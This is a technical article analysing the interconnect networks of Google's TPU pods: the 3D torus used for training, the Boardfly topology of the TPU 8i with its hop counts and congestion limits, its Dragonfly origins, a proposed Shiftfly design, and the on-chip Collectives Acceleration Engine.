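| 3 | Piece 3: C+D+A | Piece 4: D+A+B | Piece 1: A+B+C | Piece 2: B+C+D |

After step 3, each chip adds its own numbers to the piece it has just received, which completes the total for that piece. Chip D, for example, has the total for piece 1. Three more steps pass the totals around the ring until every chip has all four. Every message crosses one link, and no link is idle at any step. Each chip sends six quarter-size pieces, or 1.5 times the size of its gradient. With n chips the factor is 2(n − 1)/n, which is always less than 2.

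In a 3D torus, the chips can do this along one dimension after another. For 8 × 8 × 16 chips, that takes 2 × (7 + 7 + 15) = 58 steps. If the gradient is 1 GB, each chip sends almost 2 GB, which takes about 20 milliseconds over one Ironwood link. If each step also adds a delay of one microsecond, the 58 steps add 58 microseconds, or about 0.3%. But if the chips sum only the 14 KB that represent one token in DeepSeek-V3, sending the data takes about 0.3 microseconds and the delays still add 58 microseconds. A torus therefore suits training both because the messages are large and because they go to neighbours.

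Krause makes the slightly stronger claim that the diameter never affects this kind of traffic. This is true of each message, but larger tori still need more steps.

Two experiments on 512 TPU v4 chips fit this account. Jouppi and colleagues varied both the shape of the torus and the division of the model to find faster ways to train large language models. For GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, they found a configuration that was 20% faster than an expert's. It used a 4 × 8 × 16 torus instead of the expert's 8 × 8 × 8, which raised the diameter from 12 hops to 14. For another model, they replaced a novice's 4 × 8 × 16 torus with an 8 × 8 × 8 one, and training became 2.3 times as fast. Because the division of the model also changed, neither result isolates the effect of shape, but the GPT-3 result shows that training can get faster without a shorter diameter.

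Mixture-of-experts models need all-to-all exchanges in training too. Training sends many tokens at once, so the main limit is network bandwidth rather than the number of hops.

### The network of the TPU 8t

When Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, announced the new chips, he said that Google's usual topology "didn't support latency, it supported throughput, it supported bandwidth" (ITPro, *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*, 2026). Google kept that topology for the training chip and doubled the bandwidth between chips. A 3D torus also needs only six links per chip, however large the pod. Jouppi and colleagues add in their retrospective that a single-level network is easier to program than one whose levels differ in speed.

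A pod of 9,600 chips is still too small for the largest training runs. To connect pods, Google introduced a second network, Virgo, which uses two layers of ordinary packet switches and can link more than 134,000 TPU 8t chips. Virgo is much slower per chip than the torus: ITPro gives 400 gigabits per second for traffic outside the pod, and the links inside the pod carry at least 24 times as much. There is therefore good reason to keep the heaviest communication within a pod during training. For Gemini 2.5, Google ran copies of the model on several v5p pods, combined their gradients, and spent 93% of the running time on useful training. Vahdat gives a target of more than 97% for the 8t.

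## How Boardfly connects 1,152 chips in at most seven hops

Boardfly avoids the torus's long routes by linking each cluster of 32 chips directly to every other cluster in the pod. A message to another cluster only has to reach the link to that cluster, cross it, and continue to its destination.

### Boards, groups and the pod

The smallest unit is a board of four chips. Each chip connects directly to the other three, which takes six links in total. According to Gupta and Mugazambi, another 16 links leave the board. Eight boards make a group, and each board uses 11 of its external links, all copper cables, to reach the other seven. That leaves five links per board, or 40 per group, for optical fibre. A pod has 36 groups, so each group needs 35 optical links to reach every other group directly, and five ports remain free. The fibres run through optical circuit switches, which add no hops.

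| Level | Made of | Chips | Links at this level | Longest route within it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 4 chips | 4 | 6 on the board | 1 hop |
| Group | 8 boards | 32 | 44 copper | 3 hops |
| Pod | 36 groups | 1,152 | 630 optical | 7 hops |

XPU.pub's *Google TPUv8* equates a group with a rack. Google's description does not, but the idea is plausible. ServeTheHome reports that a TPU 8t pod fills 300 racks, which works out to 32 chips per rack, the same number as in a Boardfly group. Copper signals also weaken quickly with distance, so keeping a group's cables inside one rack would make sense.

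Most of the gain comes from the optical links. The 96 optical links leaving each 64-chip cube in a torus lead to at most six neighbouring cubes, while the 35 in use in a Boardfly group lead to 35 different groups. Gupta and Mugazambi attribute the shorter routes to a larger number of direct optical links between groups. A Boardfly pod still needs fewer optical links in total, with 630 (or 720 if all the ports are in use) compared with 864 in a torus of the same size. However, each pair of groups is connected by a single optical link, which can become a bottleneck.

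### A seven-hop route, chip by chip

Suppose chip 1 on board A of group 1 (A1 for short) is sending a message to chip 4 on board D of group 20. The only optical link between the two groups runs from chip F3 in group 1 to chip C2 in group 20.

| Hop | From | To | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1, group 1 | A2, group 1 | On the board |
| 2 | A2, group 1 | F1, group 1 | Copper |
| 3 | F1, group 1 | F3, group 1 | On the board |
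| 4 | F3, group 1 | C2, group 20 | Optical |
| 5 | C2, group 20 | C3, group 20 | On the board |
| 6 | C3, group 20 | D1, group 20 | Copper |
| 7 | D1, group 20 | D4, group 20 | On the board |

The first hop is necessary because board A's cable to board F is attached to A2, not A1. The third is necessary because that cable ends at F1 and the optical link starts at F3. The same happens in reverse in group 20. No pair of chips needs more than seven hops, and many need fewer. A message from F3 to C2, for example, takes only one hop, and the route described here would take six if the cable to board F were attached to A1.

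Only one of the seven hops is optical. A 16-hop route through an 8 × 8 × 16 torus has four optical hops, because it crosses between cubes once along each short side and twice along the long side.

Krause checked the seven-hop figure with a short proof and a computer model of the pod as a graph. In the model, the chips farthest apart were exactly seven hops from each other. Each chip had 5.84 links on average, which matches one copper link per pair of boards and one optical link per pair of groups. The seven-hop limit therefore does not depend on the extra copper links or the free optical ports. The model confirms Google's arithmetic but does not measure how long a hop takes on real hardware.

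Seven hops is still well above the theoretical minimum. Each chip has seven links, three on its board and four leading off it, so at most seven chips are one hop away. Each of those has six other links, so at most 42 chips are two hops away, 252 are three away and 1,512 are four away. Including the first chip, that makes at most 1,814 chips within four hops. Krause concludes that a pod of 1,152 chips could in principle have a diameter of four, though such a network may be impossible to build. The calculation also leaves out cable length, bisection and resistance to failures, and Krause says Boardfly gains on all three in return for its longer routes.

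### The average route

Gupta and Mugazambi give only the maximum distance, but we can estimate the average from the wiring. If each board spreads its external links evenly over its four chips, a chip sending data to another board in the same group has a one-in-four chance of having the copper link to that board. Otherwise the data needs one hop to reach the chip that has it, which adds 0.75 hops on average. The same applies on the receiving board, and the copper link itself is one hop, so the average route between chips on different boards of the same group is 0.75 + 1 + 0.75 = 2.5 hops.

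Now take a chip that needs a particular optical link. Any of the group's 32 chips may hold it. One of the 32 is the sender itself (no hops), three are on the same board (one hop), and 28 are on other boards (2.5 hops on average). That averages 2.28 hops. A route between groups has a stretch like this at both ends, so its average length is:

2.28 + 1 + 2.28 = 5.56 hops

Including the 31 chips in the sender's own group brings the average down to about 5.5 hops. If each board uses its four extra copper links to connect a second time to four of its neighbours, through different chips at both ends, the average drops to about 5.1.

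Detours can lower the hop count a little more. For example, if a chip's optical link connects to a chip in group 9 whose neighbor has a link to group 20, a message can reach group 20 in three hops and its destination in at most six. That is one hop fewer than the longest direct route, but it uses two optical links instead of one.

Boardfly's average distance between chips is about a third shorter than the torus's eight hops and roughly a quarter shorter than the twisted torus's average of about seven. Its maximum distance is 56% shorter than the torus's.

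The average improves less because Boardfly mainly eliminates long routes. In the 8 × 8 × 16 torus, distances range widely around eight hops, and 575 of the other 1,023 chips are more than seven hops from any given chip. In Boardfly, most chips are five to seven hops away, and between 11% and 24% are at the seven-hop maximum, depending on how Google uses the extra copper links.

A message occupies a link at every hop, so reducing the average hop count by a third means the same messages make a third fewer link crossings. The maximum hop count matters for an all-to-all across the whole pod, because the exchange can't finish until the slowest message arrives.

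A single token in a mixture-of-experts model falls between the two, because it has to wait for the farthest of its experts. If a token goes to eight experts on randomly chosen chips, the farthest is on average about 12 hops away in the torus and just under seven in Boardfly, a reduction of a little over 40%.

### Smaller jobs gain less

These comparisons assume that a model occupies all or nearly all of the pod. An operator can also assign a job to only some of the groups. Krause points out that any selection of groups remains fully connected, so the operator does not need to reset the optical switches. But the distances stay long. The table compares slices of a Boardfly pod with untwisted tori of the same size, using direct routes and the same assumptions as above.

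| Chips | Boardfly, longest | Torus, longest | Boardfly, average | Torus, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3 | 5 | 2.2–2.4 | 2.6 |
| 64 | 7 | 6 | 3.7–4.0 | 3.0 |
| 128 | 7 | 8 | 4.4–4.8 | 4.0 |
| 256 | 7 | 10 | 4.8–5.2 | 5.0 |
| 512 | 7 | 12 | 5.0–5.4 | 6.0 |
| 1,024 | 7 | 16 | 5.1–5.5 | 8.0 |

Boardfly has shorter routes within a single group, but for a job on 64 chips, the torus has both a lower maximum and a lower average hop count. At 128 chips, Boardfly has the lower maximum, but the torus still has the lower average. Boardfly is clearly better on both measures only at 512 chips or more.

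An operator could improve the small slices by resetting the switches, if the cabling allows it. If all 40 optical ports in one group were connected to the 40 in another, every chip could have its own link to the other group, and no route between the 64 chips would take more than four hops.

### The Dragonfly design

Gupta and Mugazambi say that Boardfly takes its principles from Dragonfly, a supercomputer network. Kim, Dally and colleagues designed Dragonfly (*Technology-Driven, Highly-Scalable Dragonfly Topology*, 2008) for machines whose processors communicate through separate routers, which are chips that only forward data.

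Their main aim was to save money on long cables. At the time, optical cables had a higher fixed cost than copper but cost less per metre, so they were cheaper beyond about 10 metres. It made sense to use few optical cables and make them long. Ideally, a message would cross only one of them. But if every router had a direct link to every other router, a machine with a million processors would need routers with about 2,000 ports. Routers with 64 ports were available, and the paper considered 128 feasible.

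The solution was to make a group of routers act as one very large router. In a small example from the paper, each group has four routers. Each router has seven ports, with two leading to processors, three to the other routers in the group and two to other groups. The group therefore has eight links to other groups, enough to reach eight of them directly, so the machine can have nine groups and 72 processors. A message needs at most three hops between routers: one to the router linked to the destination's group, one to that group, and one to the destination's router. With 64-port routers, the same design can connect more than 256,000 processors without adding a hop.

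Supercomputers later adopted Dragonfly. The 2019 paper *Ramanujan Graphs and the Spectral Gap of Supercomputing Topologies* gives the example of Perlmutter, whose Cray Slingshot network connects 64-port switches in a Dragonfly.

Kim and colleagues ran most of their simulations on a Dragonfly with about 1,000 processors, and its proportions are remarkably close to those of a Boardfly pod:

| | Simulated Dragonfly | Boardfly |
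|---|---|---|
| Smallest unit | 1 router with 4 processors | 1 board with 4 chips |
| Units per group | 8 | 8 |
| Links from each unit to the rest of its group | 7 | 11 |
| Long links from each unit | 4 | 5 |
| Groups | 33 | 36 |
| Processors or chips | 1,056 | 1,152 |
| Longest direct route | 3 hops between routers | 7 hops between chips |

The main difference is that Boardfly has no separate routers. A Dragonfly router passes data from one port to another internally, but in Boardfly the data may arrive at one chip on a board and have to leave from another, which adds a hop. Four of the seven hops in the longest route are between chips on the same board. Along that route, six chips forward the message between the sender and the receiver.

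Chips in Google's torus also forward each other's data. Vahdat says that putting the network connections and the processor on one chip greatly reduces the power needed to move data across a pod. The drawback is that each chip's links also carry other chips' traffic.

A Dragonfly group can take several forms. *Study of Workload Interference with Intelligent Routing on Dragonfly* (2024) mentions groups whose routers all link to one another, form a two-dimensional array or form a tree. Boardfly's version has two levels, the chips on each board and the boards in the group.

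The Dragonfly paper also suggests why Google gives each board 11 copper links when seven would connect it to all its neighbours. A message between groups usually crosses one long link and two local links, one at each end. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend about twice as many local links as long ones, and more if in doubt, so that the expensive long links can run at full capacity. Boardfly's ratio is 11 to 5. If each pair of boards had only one copper link and traffic were even among all the chips, a copper link would carry about 11% more data than an optical one. The extra links would relieve some of that load, but each board would still have only one cable to three of its seven neighbours.

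In the paper's cost model, a Dragonfly with about 1,000 processors was 62% cheaper than a 3D torus. That saving does not apply to TPUs, because the model uses 2008 prices and includes the cost of separate routers.

### Is the board a ring?

Google's descriptions of the board are inconsistent. Gupta and Mugazambi call its chips "fully connected" in two places and a "four-chip ring" in a third, and Vahdat's announcement also uses "fully connected". In a four-chip ring, opposite chips are two hops apart, so the longest route, which crosses four boards, would take 2 + 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 11 hops by the same count as before. Google's figure of seven therefore suggests that the chips are fully connected.

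Judging by the number of links, the four chips on a board seem to be connected in a ring rather than each to all the others. A board has 16 external links, or four per chip. A ring would add two, giving each chip six links, the same as in a 3D torus, while full connection would add three, giving it seven. The chip's total bandwidth of 19.2 terabits per second divides into six links of 3.2 terabits per second, exactly twice the speed of an Ironwood link. With seven links, each would run at an unusual 2.74 terabits per second. The TPU 8t has the same total bandwidth and uses six links in its torus.

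Both descriptions are consistent with a maximum of seven hops. If the chips on a board form a ring, each would have two links on the board and an average of 2.75 copper links. Up to about 21 of the other 31 chips in its group could then be within two hops, so three hops might be enough to reach them all if the cables are well placed. Alternatively, each chip may link directly to every other chip on its board and divide the bandwidth of six links among seven. The average distances estimated above assume these direct links, and a ring would change them somewhat.

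### 1,152 chips or 1,024?

Gupta and Mugazambi write that a pod has 1,152 chips, but also that its 36 groups have "up to 1,024 active chips". Four of the groups are most likely spares, since 32 groups of 32 chips make 1,024. Four spares would be one group in nine, the same proportion as Ironwood's 16 spare cubes out of 144.

Every group already has a link to every other, so the software could easily replace a broken group with a spare, and no route would become longer than seven hops. If 128 of the chips are spares, a single job can use at most 1,024, and totals for the full 1,152, such as the pod's 442 GB of SRAM, are an eighth higher than what one job can use.

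### Switches and other layouts

SemiAnalysis' glossary entry *Boardfly* describes the network as "a fabric of high-radix switches" (switches with many ports) instead of direct links between neighbours. This conflicts with Google's account, in which the only switches are optical, and with ServeTheHome's report from Hot Chips, which puts the networking hardware in the chip's own I/O die. The glossary may be using "switch" loosely for the chips that forward data. If Boardfly did have separate packet switches, the chips would not have to carry each other's traffic, and the count of seven chip-to-chip hops would no longer describe the route.

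Google also said at Hot Chips that the 8i supports several topologies, including Boardfly. ServeTheHome does not list the others. A chip with six or more links could also form a 3D torus, which would suit 64-chip jobs, where the torus has shorter routes.

Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security* reports that Google has since used Boardfly in the TPU 8tx, which has the same silicon as its 8t training chip. The same chip design can therefore work in a torus or in Boardfly. If the 8t has only the six links that a torus needs, the chips on each 8tx board are probably connected in a ring.

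Comparing the 8t with the 8tx also comes close to comparing the two networks directly. According to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, Google claims that the 8tx has up to two times lower latency than the 8t. But the 8tx also has a different host processor, an AMD Epyc instead of Google's Axion, so the network may not account for all of the difference.

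## What Boardfly gives up: congestion and the limit on size

Shorter routes reduce latency, but a network that has them may carry less data. Ma and Patterson list Dragonfly among the designs that "may diminish bandwidth but improve latency", and StorageReview writes that Boardfly gives up bandwidth in ring collectives to speed up all-to-all exchanges. How much Boardfly can carry depends on which chips are sending to which. It can carry more than a plain torus when every chip sends equally to every other, but far less when one group sends mainly to one other group.

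### Counting links at 1,024 chips

An 8 × 8 × 16 torus and a Boardfly network of 32 groups both have 1,024 chips. For this comparison, all links are assumed to run at the same speed, each pair of groups to have one optical link, and messages to spread evenly over the shortest routes.

Splitting the torus in half across its long side cuts two links in each of 64 rings, so its bisection is 128 links. Splitting the Boardfly pod into two sets of 16 groups cuts one link for every pair of groups on opposite sides, or 16 × 16 = 256 links.

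Suppose every chip sends one parcel to every other chip. Each half of the network has 512 chips, so 512 × 512 = 262,144 parcels cross the middle in each direction. Each of the torus's 128 links there carries 2,048 parcels, while each of Boardfly's 256 carries 1,024. The links along the torus's short sides also carry only 1,024 each, so the links along its long side determine when the exchange finishes.

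If each chip is handling 32 tokens and sends eight 7 KB copies of each token to randomly chosen chips, an optical link in Boardfly carries about 1.8 MB in each direction. *MoX* (Cohen, Amir and colleagues, 2026), a study of mixture-of-experts traffic from the Technion and Nvidia, puts the speed of a Boardfly link at 400 GB per second. If that figure counts both directions, the transfer takes 9 microseconds, compared with 18 on the torus's long side. At this batch size, Boardfly's extra capacity may save as much time as its shorter routes do.

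The factor of two depends on how Google wires the four-chip boards, and its descriptions don't make this clear. If the chips on a board are fully connected, an on-board link carries at most about 950 parcels and the optical links remain the busiest. But each chip may then have to divide its bandwidth among seven links instead of six, which would reduce Boardfly's advantage to a factor of about 1.7. If the four chips form a ring, a board has only four internal links, and some messages must cross two of them. Each internal link would carry roughly 1,500 to 1,900 parcels, depending on where the extra copper cables attach. This would make the boards the bottleneck and reduce the advantage to between 1.1 and 1.4.

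Google can also improve on a plain torus with the same hardware. On TPU v4, twisting a slice of the same proportions raised all-to-all throughput 1.63-fold. With a similar gain at 1,024 chips, a fully connected Boardfly would have only about 1.2 times the throughput of the twisted torus, even with equal link speeds. The irregular wiring that Green and colleagues propose could close much or all of the remaining gap.

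One simulation does favour Boardfly for mixture-of-experts models. *Coco* (2026), a paper on an AI assistant for chip designers, compares the torus and Boardfly with the same batch size and the same division of the model. Switching to Boardfly moved the bottleneck from communication to arithmetic. The paper gives no timings for this result, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

### When one group sends to one other group

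If all 32 chips in group 1 send data to group 20 by the direct route, they share one optical link, which carries 200 GB per second in that direction. Each chip gets 6.25 GB per second, about half a per cent of what it can send in total, while the links from group 1 to the other 30 groups are idle.

In a torus, two neighbouring 4 × 4 × 2 blocks of 32 chips can have 16 links between them. If each chip sends only to the next chip along one dimension, as in the ring all-reduce used in training, every message has its own link.

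Mixture-of-experts models are unlikely to cause such severe congestion, because the router scatters tokens over many chips. Cohen and colleagues add that modern training methods encourage models to use their experts evenly. Engineers can also place the experts of different layers at random, so that a heavily used expert in one layer does not keep overloading the same chip. StorageReview points out that a large pod has room for several copies of each expert, which helps when some receive more tokens than others.

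Moving a KV cache is a more plausible cause of congestion. Suppose an operator uses one group for prefill and another for decode. A 100,000-token conversation in DeepSeek-V3 has a cache of about 3.5 GB at one byte per number, and sending it over a single link takes about 17 milliseconds. Several users' caches would have to queue. Putting the first half of a model's layers in one group and the second half in another also sends all the traffic between the halves over one link.

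### Small slices have few optical links

The same shortage affects any job that uses only a few groups. A two-group slice has 64 chips but only one optical link between its halves, unless it also uses links from groups running other jobs. A 64-chip torus has 32 links between its halves.

| Chips | Groups | Boardfly, standard wiring | Boardfly, rewired for the job | Torus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2 | 1 | 40 | 32 |
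| 128 | 4 | 4 | about 53 | 32 |
| 256 | 8 | 16 | about 91 | 64 |
| 512 | 16 | 64 | about 171 | 128 |
| 1,024 | 32 | 256 | about 330 | 128 |

The table counts the links between two equal sets of groups in Boardfly and between two halves of the torus. With the standard wiring, Boardfly has fewer of these links than the torus up to 512 chips. Boardfly's count grows with the square of the number of groups, so a job on half the pod has a quarter as many links between its halves as the full pod does.

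The "rewired" column assumes that the optical circuit switches can point all 40 of a group's ports at other groups in the same job. Boardfly would then have more links than the torus at every size. The switches' mirrors take milliseconds to seconds to move, which is short compared with most jobs, but Google has not said whether it rewires slices this way.

Krause considers it an advantage that Boardfly slices work without resetting the switches, but a small job that relies on this leaves most of its optical ports unused.

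### Detours through a third group

Supercomputers with Dragonfly networks have the same weakness, and researchers have a standard test for it. The routing paper *Q-adaptive* (2024) describes a traffic pattern in which every node sends to a random node in the group a fixed number of places after its own, so all the direct routes from one group use the same link. Direct routing performs very poorly on this kind of traffic, according to *Leveraging InfiniBand Controller to Configure Deadlock-Free Routing Engines for Dragonflies* (2025).

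The usual remedy, Valiant routing, sends each message to a randomly chosen third group and from there to its destination. In a 32-group pod, this gives group 1 another 30 routes to group 20. If no other group is sending, each chip's share of the bandwidth from group 1 to group 20 could rise from 6.25 to about 194 GB per second. If every group is sending to the next group, the gain is about half as large because each message uses two optical links instead of one, but each group could send about 15 times as much as over its direct link alone.

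Detours are longer than direct routes. A detour passes through three groups, with up to three hops inside each and two optical hops between them, so it can take 11 hops. Under the same assumptions as for direct routes, the average is about nine hops, slightly more than the plain torus's average of eight. Many Dragonfly systems also send the message through a random router in the middle group, which avoids overloading that group's own links. On Boardfly, a route like this could take 14 hops, almost as many as the longest route in the torus.

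Sending all traffic on detours would waste capacity whenever the direct links are free, so adaptive routing chooses between the direct route and a detour for each message. The best-known method, UGAL, multiplies the length of the queue on each route by the number of hops and picks the route with the smaller product. If 20 messages are waiting for a seven-hop direct route and five for an 11-hop detour, the products are 140 and 55, so the next message takes the detour. Designers can add a constant to favour one kind of route.

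UGAL can estimate congestion along a route only from the queue at the first hop. The overloaded optical link may be several hops away, so its congestion is detectable at the sender only after the queues have backed up that far. Even then, the first-hop queue doesn't show whether the congestion is on the optical link or on a cable within the sender's own group.

Wang, Dong and Lei (2026), in *Rethinking Adaptive Routing on Dragonfly*, examined how often that matters. They mapped the direct routes in networks of 1,056 to 40,200 nodes, with each node sending to one random partner. Of the routes that had to share a link with another route, about a third shared only links inside a group. A message on such a route needs only a one-hop detour within the group, but UGAL may send it through a third group, which uses a second long link. Their method, which adds these one-hop detours, raised maximum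 throughput by up to 30% over the best alternative they considered practical to build.

Adaptive routing also takes up space on the chip because it needs more buffers. Messages can block one another permanently if each occupies a buffer that the next one needs. Designers prevent this by giving successive stages of a route separate buffers. In a Dragonfly, direct routes need two sets and detours through a third group need four, according to Wang and colleagues. They also write that most Ethernet switches support only shortest routes, though InfiniBand and specialised supercomputer chips can choose detours. The weakness is evidently manageable with suitable hardware, since six of the ten fastest supercomputers in June 2026 used a Dragonfly-based network.

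### How Google routes messages is not public

Google does not appear to have disclosed whether TPU 8i chips can choose detours. Gupta and Mugazambi write only that XLA, Google's compiler, "handles the complex translation of the Boardfly topology". On TPU v4, software set the routes when a job started. ServeTheHome's report from Hot Chips says Google designs its compiler and hardware together to leave as little work as possible for run time. That would also fit fixed routes. Fixed routes can include detours, but they cannot change when a queue forms while the job is running.

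Cohen and colleagues show that fixed routing rules can still do much better than taking the shortest route. They modelled a Boardfly pod of 1,024 chips and gave it traffic based on recordings from DeepSeek-V3, scaled up to a model with about 4,000 experts per layer, four on each chip. When traffic took the shortest route, the busiest cable always ran between groups. The busiest link in their evaluation carried up to 1.35 times the average load.

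Normally, a chip sends a separate copy of a token to each of the token's experts. The MoX method lets a chip that has received the token pass it on to another chip that needs it, so fewer copies travel the whole way from the sender. When several chips could pass it on, MoX chooses among them using a weight for each link. The weights, calculated before the job starts, are meant to steer traffic away from links that tend to fill up.

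The load on the busiest cable fell by up to 47% with training batches and by up to 42% with the smaller batches used in inference. Passing tokens along accounted for about 33 percentage points of the reduction in both cases, and the link weights accounted for the rest. These figures are calculated loads, not running times, but the two matched closely in the group's simulations of smaller networks. The method would require the chips to forward tokens one by one instead of in large blocks.

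So software could relieve much of the ordinary congestion in mixture-of-experts traffic. It would not remove the group-to-group congestion, where the data has different destinations and most of it has to be routed around the one direct link.

### Why a pod cannot keep growing

Linking every group directly to every other also limits the size of the network. With G groups, each needs G − 1 optical ports. A Boardfly group has 40 ports, so the network can have at most 41 groups, or 1,312 chips. Google's 36 groups are close to that limit. Krause calculates that a machine with 400,000 chips would have 12,500 groups, each needing 12,499 ports.

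Larger groups would allow a larger network. A group of 64 chips would have 80 optical ports, enough to connect 81 groups, or 5,184 chips. But each of the group's 16 boards would need a copper link to each of the other 15, and a board has only 11 such links. Either some messages would need an extra hop within the group, or Google would have to redesign the board.

Another option is to join pods with a further level of links. A message to another pod may then have to travel to a group with a link out of its own pod, cross that link, and travel through the second pod to its destination. Each additional group on the route adds at most four hops, one optical and three inside the group.

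Krause extends the Moore bound, the calculation that gave a theoretical minimum of four hops for one pod, to show how much room for improvement there might be. With seven links per chip, a network with a maximum distance of seven hops could contain at most 391,910 chips. Boardfly connects 1,152 chips with the same maximum distance. However, nobody knows how to build a network that reaches the bound.

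### Shiftfly, a proposal for larger networks

Krause's own design, Shiftfly, keeps Boardfly's boards and 32-chip groups and changes only the optical links between groups. Each group has a label, such as ABC, in which no two adjacent symbols are the same. Group ABC's outgoing links lead to groups whose labels begin with BC and end with any symbol except C. A message from ABC to XYZ goes through BCX and CXY. Each step drops the first symbol of the current group's label and adds the next symbol from the destination's label. The two labels determine the route, so the chips need no routing table.

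With 21 symbols and three-symbol labels, there are 21 × 20 × 20 = 8,400 possible groups, or 268,800 chips. Each group needs 20 ports for outgoing routes and 20 for incoming ones, which matches Boardfly's 40 ports per group. Any group is at most three optical links from any other, so the longest route takes 15 hops (three optical, plus up to three within each of the four groups on the route).

Krause compared the two designs by building them as graphs in software and counting hops. Within a pod, the Boardfly graph followed Google's published wiring. For larger systems, Krause randomly connected each group's five spare optical ports to other pods.

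| Chips | Groups | Shiftfly, longest route | Boardfly, longest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,152 | 36 | 11 hops | 7 hops |
| 4,608 | 144 | 11 hops | 15 hops |
| 18,432 | 576 | 15 hops | 15 hops |
| 73,728 | 2,304 | 15 hops | 19 hops |
| 268,800 | 8,400 | 15 hops | 23 hops |
| 400,000 | 12,500 | 19 hops | 23 hops |

Boardfly is clearly better for a single pod, and Krause writes that nothing in the study suggests Google should have built the TPU 8i differently. Shiftfly has shorter routes at most larger sizes, but they are only 17% shorter at 400,000 chips. For systems too large to measure completely, Krause counted distances from a random sample of 120 to 256 starting points, so the true maximum distance could be higher.

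Shiftfly is also harder to divide among jobs. Krause selected sets of 16 to 2,048 groups and found that, at every size, some groups had no route to one another within the set, so an operator would have to reset the optical switches for each job. After a reset, a message within a slice of 128 groups crosses at most two links between groups, compared with three in Boardfly. In a slice of 36 groups, it crosses at most two, compared with one in Boardfly. Krause recommends keeping Boardfly for many small, short-lived jobs inside one pod.

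The study counts hops but does not simulate queues, so it does not establish how fast either network would be. Shiftfly's labels give only one route between any two groups. Krause says balancing the load would require detours and calls their effect the most important missing part of the work. Long, irregular cabling is another difficulty, though an operator that already has optical switches can make the connections with mirrors.

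Krause had hoped that Shiftfly would reduce traffic when many agents request the same data, because their requests could merge along the way. In a simulation with 32 agents per query, most of the reduction came from placing the data close to the agents, which cut traffic by 21.5% on Boardfly. With equally good placement, Shiftfly's remaining advantage was 2.9%. The number of agents and their behavior were assumed rather than measured on a real service.

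### One pod for serving, many for training

The limit on size matters less for serving because one pod can hold a very large model. StorageReview puts the memory of 1,024 active chips at about 295 TB. At one byte per weight, that is enough for more than 400 copies of DeepSeek-V3. A model with 10 trillion weights would use less than 4% of it, leaving the rest for users' KV caches.

Once a pod is full, an operator can serve more users by running another copy of the model on a second pod. One user's answer does not depend on another's, so the two pods need not exchange data for every token. An ordinary data-centre network can deliver each new request to whichever pod has room. A follow-up question should preferably go to the pod that holds the conversation's KV cache, because otherwise the cache has to be moved or computed again.

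Training is harder to split up because copies of the model on different pods have to combine their gradients before they can continue. Using only one pod would avoid traffic between pods but take too long. Ignoring communication time, a run that takes three months on 100,000 chips would take about 24 years on 1,024 chips of the same speed. The TPU 8t therefore needs both its larger pod and the Virgo network.

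## Collective operations and the engine built to speed them up

Boardfly shortens the path between chips, but a collective operation also takes time inside each chip. In an all-reduce, a chip has to detect that data has arrived, add its own numbers and send the result on. Google built the Collectives Acceleration Engine (CAE) to speed up this work.

The work inside the chip recurs several times in a single operation. Google has not published the all-reduce algorithm that a Boardfly pod uses, but if the chips on each board are fully connected, the wiring allows one with seven rounds. Three rounds add up the numbers within each group: the chips on a board exchange their numbers, the boards exchange their sums over the copper links, and the chips on each board exchange what they have just received. In the fourth round, the groups exchange their sums over the optical links. These sums arrive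 at different chips in each group, so the group needs three more rounds to add them up. A chip has to finish adding before it can send, so for small messages the whole operation takes roughly:

7 × (time on the link + time inside the chip)

### One step, with and without the engine

JAX is Google's library for numerical computing, and Pallas is its language for low-level TPU programs, known as kernels. A tutorial, JAX's *Distributed Computing in Pallas for TPUs*, includes a kernel for a reduce-scatter, the half of an all-reduce that adds up the numbers but leaves each chip with only its share of the totals. The tutorial uses TPU v4 chips. On a chip built like the TPU 8i but without the CAE, one step of the same kernel would go as follows:

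1. Chip B signals to chip A that it has room in a buffer. Without this signal, a fast sender could overwrite numbers that B has not read yet.
2. A's partial sum arrives at B's I/O die, crosses to a compute die and goes into the buffer, which is in HBM.
3. B waits until a counter shows that all the data has arrived.
4. B copies the sum from HBM into SRAM, because its arithmetic units cannot work on data in HBM.
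5. B adds its own numbers and writes the result back to HBM.
6. When chip C has signalled that it has room, B sends the result back through the I/O die and on to C.

This code was written for teaching, and a better kernel could avoid some of the trips to HBM, since a TPU can also write directly into another chip's SRAM. But the data would still have to cross to the compute die and back.

The CAE adds the numbers in the I/O die, next to the network hardware. According to ServeTheHome, Google's speakers at Hot Chips said this avoids both the transfer to the compute die and the HBM accesses. In the seven-round all-reduce, data could cross between the dies twice instead of 14 times, once when the chip's own numbers leave the compute die and once when the total comes back. Ma and Patterson had similarly recommended that inference chips have the compute engine close to the network interface and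 store small arriving packets in SRAM.

Ma and Patterson give a rough latency of 10 to 100 nanoseconds for one HBM read, so even a hundred reads in a row would take no more than 10 microseconds. Signalling and waiting may well take longer than the reads. Gupta and Mugazambi write that the CAE speeds up synchronisation as well as addition, but they do not explain how.

### What "up to 5x" covers

Gupta and Mugazambi say the on-chip latency of collectives is reduced by a factor of five, while Vahdat says "up to 5x". The comparison appears to be with Ironwood, but Google does not say which collectives it measured or how large the messages were. XPU.pub noted after the announcement that Google had not explained the improvement or given a figure for overall performance.

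Cutting the on-chip time to a fifth removes 80% of it. This makes a collective 40% shorter if it spends half its time inside the chips and half on the links, or 16% shorter if only a fifth of its time is inside the chips. This reduction does not apply to time on the links, time spent waiting for a slower chip, or the rest of a decode step, such as reading weights and the KV cache.

Large messages would gain very little from the engine. Sail Research's *Chasing Speed of Light on TPU v6e* describes how engineers outside Google tuned Google's Gemma 4 31B model on four older TPU v6e chips. With a prompt of 8,192 tokens, each all-reduce took 788 microseconds, and the engineers calculated that sending the data over the links accounted for 734 of them. An engine that removed all the remaining time would have shortened the operation by only 7%. During decode for 32 users, the same all-reduce would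 carry 1/256 of the data and need about 3 microseconds on the links, so a delay of a few microseconds inside the chips would double the total.

The engine also does less in some collectives than in others. The CAE can help only with synchronisation when a mixture-of-experts layer dispatches tokens to its experts, because that step involves no addition. The chips do have to sum the results that come back.

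### How much time collectives took on Ironwood

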